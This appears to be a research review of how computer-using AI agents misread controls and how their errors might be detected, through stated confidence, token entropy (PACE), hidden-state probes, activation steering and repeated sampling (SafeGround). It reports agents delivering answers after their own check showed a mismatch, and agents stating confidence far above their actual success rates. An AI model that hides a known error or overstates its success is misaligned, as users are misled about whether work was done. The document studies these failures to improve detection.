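Most of the failures in the breakdown probably also come from weaker agents. Hu and colleagues made 2,250 test cases from the failures, 1,867 of them from three open models that complete between 5% and 18% of shorter tasks on the same simulated computer. The proportions may be different for strong agents.

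Even so, the contrast with older data is large. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors make up 84.3% of root causes in AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations, and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, where researchers inserted the errors. An error-detection method developed on such data would mostly be tuned to catch execution errors. It could perform well there and still miss an agent that clicks accurately because of a false belief.

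False beliefs also take a long time to become visible. The median delay between the root cause and the first visible evidence of it was 17 steps, and 60% of the errors that became visible did so only at the final step. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open his order history at step 3, and its later steps built on that failure. The error became visible at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished.

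To find out whether agents notice such errors, Hu and colleagues returned each agent to its own failed attempts, at points from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure. The agent saw the history but received no warning, and a judge looked for any explicit recognition that something was wrong. Recognition rates right after the mistake ranged from 14% for Kimi-K3 to 26% for OpenCUA-72B, one of the weakest agents. Kimi-K3 never exceeded 19%, although it completes 67% of the shorter tasks when it starts afresh. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest single rate, 44% at five steps after the mistake, but its results come from only 139 test cases across six starting points.

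Recognising the error made little difference to the outcome. Averaged over the agents, 15.6% of runs in which the agent explicitly recognised its error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of runs in which it did not. Agents often named a problem but repaired only part of the damage or none of it. This is one practical reason to want a signal before the agent clicks, when there is nothing to repair yet.

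### Checks that share the mistake

An agent may check its work and still miss an error if the check relies on the same misreading. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of 146 tasks in scientific software, includes an example from Claude Opus 5. The agent had to reconstruct the structure of a complex molecule, archangiumide, from an image. In such drawings, wedge-shaped bonds show which atoms point towards the viewer and which point away.

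The agent spent most of its 68 steps enlarging parts of the image and mapping atoms and bonds by hand. It then converted the structure it had settled on into another file format and back, and recalculated the chemical formula and a standard identifier. The formula and the connections between atoms were right, but the agent had misread the three-dimensional arrangement, and the run scored zero. The conversions preserved this error, which a comparison with the original drawing could have exposed.

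The main discussion of this run attributes the failure to checks that reproduced the error, but according to a figure caption, the agent's own final check revealed a mismatch. If the caption is right, the agent had a warning and delivered the answer anyway.

Archangiumide's wedges are symbols in a picture, but the same thing can happen with a control. Suppose the agent in the museum clicks the tray, sees the icon turn solid, and concludes that the download has finished. It has checked the new screen, but it relied on the same belief about the icon that the check was supposed to test. Looking for the file in the downloads folder would be an independent check, because archiving a record puts no file there, whatever the agent believes about the icon.

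*OSWorld-Science* also classifies 1,530 runs from twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by the output each run left. Of these runs, 402 received full credit. Among 1,100 unsuccessful runs, 667 ended without the required file, 400 produced a file with wrong content and 33 produced an invalid file. Nearly all the runs without a file had reached their step limit.

The 400 files with wrong content are the most likely place to find agents that misread something and carried on, but the labels don't record why the content was wrong. A wrong measurement might come from a misread menu, a click in the wrong place or a gap in the agent's knowledge of chemistry. The four strongest models ended without a file in only 1–25% of their runs, compared with 60–78% for five weaker ones. As agents improve, more of their failures may therefore be finished but wrong results, which users can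 more easily mistake for success than a missing file.

### What a decisive click can hide

An agent that always takes the most probable action will click the museum's tray whether the agent is unsure or nearly certain, and the coordinates it sends don't show which. Explicit recognition, which Hu and colleagues counted, has a similar limitation, because an agent can be unsure without writing that it is.

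*OSWorld-Science* measured how much agents commented on their actions, how much of their output was thinking and how often they repeated themselves. After controlling for differences between models and between tasks, it found that none of these measures predicted whether an agent got full credit.

ConflictGuard, the remedy that Huang and colleagues built for ConflictGUI, instead needs access to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes its input. For each of the 600 pairs set aside earlier, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model began to write its action. They subtracted the state for the workable instruction from the state for its conflicting partner, then extracted the main direction along which these differences vary. They did this separately for instructions that contradict themselves and for those that contradict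 the screen.

When a new instruction arrives, ConflictGuard compares the current hidden state $h$ with each of these directions $d$. If the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$ for either one, it adds a second vector $v$ to the hidden states in several of the model's layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \quad \text{if } \cos(h, d) > \theta.$$

The vector $v$ comes from contrasting the model's states while it processes a reply that stops with its states while it processes a reply that clicks. Adding $v$ therefore pushes the model towards stopping, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Researchers call this activation steering.

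ConflictGuard combines steering with the written reminder. Across five open models, it raised average success on conflicts from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on workable instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The threshold is needed to keep that drop small. When the researchers applied steering to every instruction, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on workable ones fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

Testing each part alone gives more information about what the models had represented internally. The conflict scores here average the two kinds of conflict.

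| Model and instructions | Neither | Reminder only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B, conflicts | 1.4 | 3.1 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B, workable | 74.6 | 73.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, conflicts | 11.4 | 40.8 | 48.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, workable | 74.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, conflicts | 8.4 | 41.8 | 14.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, workable | 77.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 76.4 |

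UI-Venus almost never stopped, even with the reminder, and its behaviour alone would suggest that it couldn't recognise a conflict. With steering, it stopped on nearly half the conflicts and did seven points worse on workable instructions. Steering could be this selective only if the model's hidden states already differed between conflicts and workable instructions. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since steering alone helped Qwen3-VL-32B little and the reminder helped it more.

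A difference in hidden states does not necessarily mean that the model understood the conflict. AI models wrote the conflicting instructions, and an odd phrase such as "but do not touch the screen" might be enough to shift the states. Huang and colleagues tested a simple classifier that used only the instruction's words. Paired with Qwen3-VL-8B, it achieved 39% on self-contradictory instructions, close to the 43% from steering alone, so wording could explain much of the signal in those cases. On instructions that contradict the screen, the classifier achieved 22%, compared with 53% for steering. This larger gap is better evidence that the hidden states reflect a comparison between the request and the screenshot.

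ConflictGuard's signal also worked on other data without readjustment, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 19% to 73% on a part of VenusBench-GD where the agent should decline to point at an unsupported or ambiguous target. But these cases contain something wrong that the model could in principle see. An agent that confidently mistakes the museum's tray for a download button detects no conflict, so its hidden states may look the same as they would for an ordinary, workable instruction.

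## Do an agent's stated confidence and its internal probabilities track its errors?

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence in a click is to ask it. For models with public weights, researchers can also look at the probabilities the model computed while generating the click. The two measures often disagree, and for single clicks the internal probabilities usually track errors better.

### Asking the model

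In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model how confident it is in a click. The first has the model rate its click from 1 to 10. The second has it criticise the click once before rating it. The third, P(True), asks whether the click is correct, with A for yes and B for no, and records the internal probability the model puts on "A".

Studies measure stated confidence on different scales. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models describe their confidence in multiple-choice answers with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

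Earlier findings gave some reason to expect that asking an agent for its confidence would work. *DirEAG* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, recounts evidence that models trained on human feedback can state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities, though they are still often overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a harness can request a confidence score with each action, with little overhead and without access to the model's internals.

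The same survey notes a weakness in this method: the agent bases its score partly on text it wrote itself. In the museum example, that text includes the agent's statement that the tray will download the record. If the agent accepts that statement, clicking the tray looks like an excellent choice. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. The scores still helped to rank actions, but they would need recalibrating before being used as probabilities.

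### Reading the probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or, in many agents, a single digit. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest internal confidence score is the average probability of the tokens in its response.

Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of only the winner:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v).$$

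Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one token, and about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) when it spreads the probability evenly over ten digits. Two distributions can have the same top probability but different entropies. For example, the entropy is 0.69 if the model gives two digits 0.5 each, and 1.50 if it gives one digit 0.5 and five others 0.1 each.

Li and colleagues noticed that averaging entropy over a coordinate's digits ignores their place value. An agent that clicks at x = 612 writes 6, then 1, then 2. Changing the 6 to a 5 moves the click 100 units, probably onto another control. Changing the 2 to a 3 moves it one unit, which rarely takes it outside the target. Their score, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), therefore weights each digit's entropy by its place value:

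$$\text{PACE}_\alpha = -\,\frac{\sum_k v_k^{\alpha}\, H(p_k)}{\sum_k v_k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $v_k$ is 100, 10 or 1 for the hundreds, tens or ones digit, and the minus sign makes higher scores mean more confidence. All digits count equally when α = 0, while the hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight when α = 1, the setting Li and colleagues use. The model already computes these entropies when it writes the click, so PACE needs no training and no second run.

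The paper illustrates the idea with two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata. The tens-digit entropies below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Right click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Entropy of tens digit | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Entropy of units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Average weighted by place | 0.35 | 1.90 |
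| P(True) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For the correct click, the weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111 = 0.35. The model had settled on a region and was unsure only of the exact pixel. For the wrong click, it was unsure of the region but sure of the last digit. The plain average ranks the correct click as more uncertain than the wrong one, and P(True) doesn't distinguish them.

The exact weights matter little, because the hundreds digit alone gives a mean AUROC of 0.847 over three agents, compared with 0.851 for PACE. The lower digits help mainly when the click and the target share a hundreds digit. For EvoCUA-8B, the tens digit is the best single predictor of errors among these clicks.

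However, place value is only a rough guide to distance. An agent deciding between x = 599 and x = 601 would be uncertain about the hundreds digit, even though the positions are only two units apart. PACE also requires the agent to write each digit as a separate token and to use a fixed coordinate scale. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose coordinates depend on the screen's resolution, weighting digits by place value made the score slightly worse than a plain average.

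### How well each score ranks clicks

Li and colleagues compared PACE with twelve other scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 click tasks in 23 professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. Each task has an instruction, a screenshot and a target box. These are the AUROC values for seven of the scores:

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
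| Rating after self-critique | 0.547 | 0.513 | 0.404 |
| P(True) | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Average token probability, whole response | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Average entropy, whole response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Average entropy, coordinate digits | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The agents' confidence ratings separate right clicks from wrong ones at near or below chance. EvoCUA tended to rate its wrong clicks higher than its right ones. Reversing its ratings would raise the AUROC from 0.395 to 0.605, but a developer would need to know in advance which agents' ratings to reverse. P(True) is below chance for EvoCUA and well above chance for the other two agents.

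PACE has the highest AUROC for every agent, and it also beats two scores that require ten extra samples per click. Place weighting raises AUROC by only 0.022 on average over the plain entropy of the coordinate digits. Most of PACE's advantage over stated ratings comes from using the model's probabilities.

These three agents are small models specially trained to operate interfaces, so their confidence ratings may be poor partly because they lost some ability to answer questions about their own work. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best confidence score obtained by asking the model had an AUROC of 0.68 for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 0.58 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its further-trained version. Some closed models do much better when asked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.86.

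A harness could use PACE to choose which clicks to hold back. If EvoCUA skips the 50% of clicks with the lowest PACE scores, it avoids 78.6% of its wrong clicks, compared with 50% if it skips at random. But most users would lose patience if the harness asked them about half of all clicks.

PACE is less effective on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of easier tasks in consumer software. Across eight agents, its AUROC ranges from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 to 0.90 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The lowest value, for MAI-UI-8B, is imprecise because that agent makes only about 70 errors in 1,272 tasks.

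### The same confidence on easy and hard software

A harness with a fixed threshold also depends on how high the scores are. Li and colleagues compared the average token probability across the whole response with the share of clicks that landed in the target.

| Agent and benchmark | Average token probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| EvoCUA-8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.875 | 0.910 |
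| MAI-UI-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.939 | 0.494 |
| MAI-UI-8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.952 | 0.945 |

EvoCUA's gap of 0.481 on professional software almost disappears on consumer software because the agent is more accurate there, while its confidence hardly changes. A developer who tested it only on consumer software would conclude that its token probabilities were well calibrated, but the agent would then fail on most clicks in Photoshop or Stata with nearly the same average confidence.

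Average token probability doesn't estimate the chance that a click is right, so the gap isn't purely overconfidence. Much of a response is formatting, which the model can write with near certainty whatever it clicks. Even if each of six coordinate digits independently had a 0.95 probability of being right, all six would be right only 74% of the time.

The size of EvoCUA's gap is also uncertain. The table shows EvoCUA being right on 35.2% of its clicks. Elsewhere in the paper, when its ScreenSpot-Pro clicks are ranked by PACE score, it is right on 81.0% of the top half. Even if all the others were wrong, it would be right on 40.5% overall, so the two results must cover different sets of clicks.

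Li and colleagues designed PACE to rank clicks, not to give probabilities, so it doesn't solve this problem. To get probabilities, a harness has to fit a conversion from PACE's output using labelled clicks.

### Probes on hidden states

Token probabilities are the last thing a model computes before it writes. Before that come the hidden states, which ConflictGuard also uses. They may contain information about an error that never reaches the output. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ as its input. The simplest kind is

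$$\hat{p}(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on clicks that they have already labelled right or wrong, and leave the agent itself unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues tested probes on four agents with public weights. For each type of signal, this is the AUROC of the best method on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Agent | Probe | Token probabilities | Asking the model |
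|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.889 | 0.804 | 0.654 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.877 | 0.780 | 0.582 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.620 |

Probes track every agent's errors better than its stated confidence does, by at least 0.20. Their advantage over token probabilities ranges from almost zero to about 0.10 and is large for both agents specially trained in clicking.

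The comparison somewhat favours probes, because they were trained on labelled clicks from the same benchmark, while the model gave its own answers without that training. A probe could learn, for instance, that agents often miss tiny icons on crowded screens, and then predict those errors well even if the agent had no doubt about the clicks. So a successful probe is evidence that the hidden states contain information related to errors, but not that the agent uses this information or could report it.

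What a probe detects also depends on its labels. Kumar and colleagues labelled a click as right if it landed in the target box, so their probes learned to predict misses. To detect misread controls, researchers could instead train the same kind of classifier on clicks labelled by whether the control did what the agent expected.

### Confidence in a whole task

A user may care more about whether the job gets done than about any one click. Most of the evidence on whether an agent's confidence tracks its success on whole tasks comes from agents that write code or search the web through text rather than a graphical interface.

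Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents on 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One agent tried to fix a problem in a body of code. Another agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success, either from the task alone before any attempt or after reading the finished fix. It could search the code but not run it. In one version, it was prompted to look for bugs before estimating.

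| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

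Gemini predicted a 77% success rate for its finished work but achieved 22%. Its estimates were also barely better than chance at distinguishing good fixes from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.51.

Reading the finished fix didn't help any of the models rank their successes above their failures. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting in the browser engine Chromium. After reading a plausible fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC between the estimates made before and after reading the fix could be due to chance, though all three are in the same direction.

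Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on successes and failures. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more on failures, which may mean that the search turned up real problems, but the sample is too small to be sure.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, difficult questions to research. The agents could search Google and read web pages as text, and they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of these runs eventually succeeded. By the end, the average had dropped to 65%, which was still far too high.

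The rankings improved much more than the averages did. Stated confidence predicted which runs would succeed with an AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through and an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, so an early score may refer to a path unrelated to the final answer. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 as it tried search terms it later dropped, then rose to 95 once it had found the right man.

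Stated confidence also beat the token-based scores at the last step for every model and every set of questions, which is the opposite of the result for clicks. *BrowseConf* (2025), which also studies web-research agents, offers a likely reason. A question about confidence can refer to the whole task, while entropy measures uncertainty about individual tokens. The coordinate digits are almost the whole answer in a click, but the last tokens in a research task may spell out a name that the model has already chosen, correctly or not.

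The advantage isn't universal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested agents that answer questions by writing and running code. On three sets of questions, AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 for stated confidence and from 0.60 to 0.70 for average token probability at the last step.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to computer-use agents. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search systematically makes agents overconfident, so part of the 77% may come from the search tool. Clicks can also change a program permanently, unlike reading a web page. *Last Step Matters* includes a small comparison with agents that type commands in a terminal, where actions also have lasting effects. Halfway through those tasks, stated confidence predicted success better, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78. Agents in graphical software might resemble these agents more closely,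 but the paper leaves desktop control to future work.

The result most relevant to misread controls comes from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which had agents rate finished runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate through code. Failed runs there leave no visible sign of failure, and the agents' stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of only 0.72 across four models. A method that looks up similar past runs and their outcomes reached 0.86. In the museum, the tray icon also turns solid without any error message, so an agent asked to rate its work would have little reason to lower its score.

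### When low entropy accompanies a false belief

For single clicks, internal signals contain information that stated ratings miss. EvoCUA's P(True) ranks its clicks worse than chance, while the entropy of the digits it wrote for the same clicks ranks them well. However, the studies that show this all score clicks by position, and an agent that misreads a control can still click in the right place.

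Uncertainty about a control's function does sometimes reach the coordinates. Suppose the agent in the museum gives the tray a probability of 0.55 of being the way to download a record, and the File menu 0.45. Call its choice of control $C$ and the position of its click $X$. The total entropy divides into two parts:

$$H(C, X) = H(C) + H(X \mid C).$$

The choice of control contributes 0.69 here. The tray and the File menu are in different places, so if the agent writes coordinates straight away, this uncertainty has to appear in the digits, where PACE could detect it.

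But agents usually write some reasoning first. Once the agent has written "I will click the tray", it has chosen its target, and the probabilities of the coordinate digits reflect only $H(X \mid C)$, the uncertainty about where the tray is. The tray is visible, so this uncertainty is close to zero and PACE gives the click a high score. The agent's doubt about which control to click showed in the probability of the word "tray", which PACE ignores. Leaving out the reasoning makes sense for predicting whether a click will land in a box, since most of those tokens have no bearing on position. But they may be more useful than the digits for predicting whether the agent understands the control.

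Checking the probabilities of every token still wouldn't help if the agent were confidently wrong about the tray from the start. If it gave the wrong option a probability of 0.97, the entropy of its choice would be only 0.13.

An agent can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is visible in its screenshot. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot of a web page together with a text description of its structure, and changed one label in the text. With the screenshot alone, seven models read the label correctly 85–93% of the time. With both, they adopted the false label in 30–75% of the cases they had read correctly from the screenshot alone. The same happened on live websites without tampering, when a clock or price changed between the text capture and the screenshot.

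In one of the models, removing the false label from the text restored the correct answer in 63% of these cases, while removing the same amount of random text did so in 3%. The model was apparently copying the label, which it can do with very little entropy.

When Zhang and colleagues had models choose what to click from a list with swapped labels, four open models clicked wrongly at least 96% of the time. Telling them to trust the screenshot made almost no difference. Adding a separate check reduced the error rate to 56–75%. The check cropped the screenshot around the chosen control, tested whether the crop showed the right label, and looked for another control if it didn't.

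## Does disagreement between repeated attempts reveal a misread control?

Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different clicks. If the agent in the museum receives the same screen and instruction ten times and clicks the tray seven times and the File menu three times, it is evidently somewhat uncertain about how to download a record. An observer can see this without access to the model's internal probabilities.

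The idea goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. The paper also suggests using the amount of agreement to estimate uncertainty. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) applies this method to clicks. It samples several clicks, places a small square around each, and chooses the area where the most squares overlap. This can find the right control when the model's single most probable answer misses it.

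### From ten clicks to one score

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses the scatter of the sampled clicks to decide whether the agent should click at all. It needs only the coordinates a model returns, so it also works on models with hidden internals.

SafeGround runs the model ten times on the same request. It divides the screenshot into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then counts the clicks in each patch and divides by ten to get the patch's density. It keeps only patches with more than 30% of the density of the densest patch, and groups those that share an edge into regions. Each region's score is the average density of its patches. The score divided by the sum of all regions' scores is the region's share $p_i$, with $p_1$ the largest.

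Suppose five of the ten museum clicks fall in one patch on the tray, three in one patch on the File menu and two in one patch on the printer. The shares are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. SafeGround calculates three kinds of uncertainty from these shares.

The first compares the top two regions, and would be 1 if they were tied:

$$U_{\text{margin}} = 1 - \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.60.$$

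The second is the entropy of the shares, divided by its maximum for that number of regions $M$:

$$U_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_i \log p_i = \frac{1.03}{1.10} = 0.94.$$

The third measures how poorly the clicks concentrate in one place:

$$U_{\text{conc}} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.$$

The final score is a weighted sum:

$$U = 0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.94 + 0.6 \times 0.62 = 0.68.$$

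The 30% rule makes the score change abruptly. With seven clicks in one patch on the tray and three in one patch on the File menu, the formulas give 0.51. With eight and two, SafeGround discards the File menu's patch, leaving one region, and the score drops to 0.04 (taking the entropy of a single region as zero). Wang and colleagues pick the click to execute at random from the ten samples, so in the second case the agent would click the File menu one time in five, despite a score that suggests almost no uncertainty.

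### Choosing a threshold

A score of 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance of error, so Wang and colleagues use held-out clicks with known targets to turn scores into a rule for accepting clicks. For each possible threshold $\tau$, they count the clicks the agent would accept ($n$), which are those with a score of at most $\tau$, and how many of these are wrong ($X$).

The observed error rate $X/n$ might be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit for the true rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the largest error rate $R$ at which $X$ or fewer errors would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring:

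$$\bar{R}(\tau) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le X) \ge \delta\}, \qquad \delta = 0.05.$$

The user chooses a maximum tolerable error rate $\alpha$, and SafeGround takes the largest threshold at which the upper bound on the error rate is no higher than $\alpha$. If the agent accepts ten clicks at some threshold and all are right, the bound is still 26%, because ten clicks are little evidence. If it accepts 100 at another threshold and 20 are wrong, the bound is about 28%. That threshold would pass if $\alpha$ were 30% but fail if it were 25%, even though the observed error rate is 20%.

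Wang and colleagues state the resulting guarantee as

$$P\bigl(P(\text{wrong} \mid U \le \hat{\tau}) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The outer probability accounts for the chance that the held-out clicks are unrepresentative. In at least 95% of random draws of those clicks, the procedure should produce a threshold at which no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of accepted clicks are wrong. This limit applies to the average over all accepted clicks, so the error rate in a single program can be higher. An agent would satisfy a 34% limit if it were wrong on 30% of its accepted clicks in familiar programs and on every accepted click in a strange program that supplied 5% of them.

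The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning new cases come from the same mix as the held-out ones. A developer who sets the threshold on Photoshop and Stata has no guarantee for the museum's program.

The proof also has a gap. It covers a single threshold fixed in advance, but the procedure tries every threshold and keeps the largest that passes. Each extra threshold tried gives a bad one another chance to pass by luck, so the proof doesn't fully establish the 95% figure. In practice, the average error rate among accepted clicks over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the chosen limit for all the models.

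### How well it works

Wang and colleagues tested six models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the same benchmark of professional software that Li and colleagues used to test PACE. They also built a cascade in which a smaller model makes the clicks that SafeGround accepts and Gemini 3 Pro handles the rest. Gemini alone was right on 53.28% of the tasks.

| Model | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, SafeGround | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with Gemini, 34% limit (%) |
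|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 52.41 | 58.66 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 45.45 | 53.44 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 41.58 | 53.68 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | not available | 0.78 | 45.69 | 55.18 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | not available | 0.82 | 40.79 | 55.18 |
| GTA1-7B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 46.88 | unattainable |

SafeGround ranks clicks better than average token probability does for every model where the two can be compared, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. It also needs ten answers per click, compared with one for PACE.

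The cascade with Holo1.5-7B beats Gemini alone by 5.38 points, or about 68 of the 1,265 test tasks. This is possible because the smaller model keeps only the clicks on which its samples agree, and it is right on these more often than Gemini is on average. With Holo1.5-3B, the gain is about two tasks, which could easily be chance, but a cascade that only matched Gemini would still save money by calling it less often.

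Even the strictest limit in the table is loose, since at 34% it allows about a third of the clicks that the agent makes without help to be wrong. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with payments and other actions that are hard to undo, but few people would let an agent approve payments at that error rate. They attribute the lack of stricter attainable limits partly to wrong clicks with low uncertainty scores, which no threshold can separate from right ones. When a limit is unattainable, SafeGround does at least report this instead of offering a threshold that fails to meet it.

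For GTA1-7B, no threshold met even a 42% limit, which gives some information about how often its samples agreed on a wrong place. If a threshold accepted 100 held-out clicks, at least 34 must have been wrong, because the bound would have met the limit with 33 errors. GTA1 had no sizeable group of low-scoring clicks that it nearly always got right.

### Ten clicks on the same wrong button

Suppose the agent in the museum is convinced that the tray downloads records, and all ten of its sampled clicks land in one patch on the tray. The clicks form one region with a share of 1. The entropy and concentration scores are zero, the margin score is at its minimum of 0.1, and the combined score is 0.02. No set of clicks can score lower, so SafeGround accepts this click at any threshold it can set, and the record disappears from the public website.

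This needn't violate the guarantee. If the museum's correct target is the File menu, the click is one of the errors the limit allows. If the test's target is the tray itself, the click counts as correct.

The samples agree because they all come from the same model with the same false belief. Let $q$ be the probability that the model chooses the tray in any one attempt. Ten independent attempts all choose it with probability $q^{10}$. If an agent chooses the tray with probability 0.55 and the File menu with probability 0.45, that is about one chance in 400, so repetition will almost certainly reveal its uncertainty. If it chooses the tray with probability 0.97, the chance that all ten attempts agree on the tray is 74%. More samples would make the estimate of $q$ more precise but add no evidence about what the tray does, so resting the pointer on the icon once would be more useful.

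Sampling has one advantage over PACE, which misses doubt about what a control does once the agent's written reasoning has settled on a target. If the harness has the model generate its reasoning again as well as its coordinates, another attempt might begin "I will open the File menu", and the doubt shows up as clicks in two separate regions.

Reasoning can also make wrong answers more uniform, though. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two sizes of the text model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. With reasoning on, this probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on the science test GPQA-Diamond, and it rose in all ten combinations of model size and test. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often,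 but the errors that remain are harder to catch by repetition.

### How often is agreement wrong?

None of these click studies directly reports how often all ten samples from one model choose the same wrong control, but direct measurements exist for text models.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, on four models and two sets of questions. It detected inconsistent errors with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the samples do not disagree on self-consistent errors. More importantly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many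 self-consistent errors. Disagreement may therefore catch a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching and reading documents. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Even when the runs agreed, about one answer in eight was wrong for these three models. For Gemini 3 Pro, more than one in four was wrong, hardly better than without the filter.

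Mehta also counted tasks on which an agent took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs and its majority answer was wrong. These made up 5.5–10% of all tasks, but 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Disagreement was worst at predicting the failures of Claude, the most accurate and most consistent of the four agents. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were right but worded differently, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

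In a study that Althoubi cites, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. He warns that students on a graduate course submitted the runs independently and nobody logged the model versions, so the figure is rough.

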